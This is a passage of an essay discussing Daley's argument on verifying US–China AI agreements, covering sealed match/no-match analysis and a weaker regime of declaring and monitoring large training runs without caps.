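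Sealed analysis weakens Daley's argument but does not refute it. If the verifying country receives only a verdict of "match" or "no match", even a more capable program at home can extract little from it. However, any doubt about the seal would also cast doubt on whether the other country is complying.

Daley also considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them, but wouldn't cap them. Each side would have warning of what the other was building, and errors would matter less because neither would have given up a capability. Even this agreement would require both sides to value that warning more than the ability to surprise each other. A country that expected a lead in AI to be lasting and decisive would have little reason to warn its rival, however well the monitoring worked.
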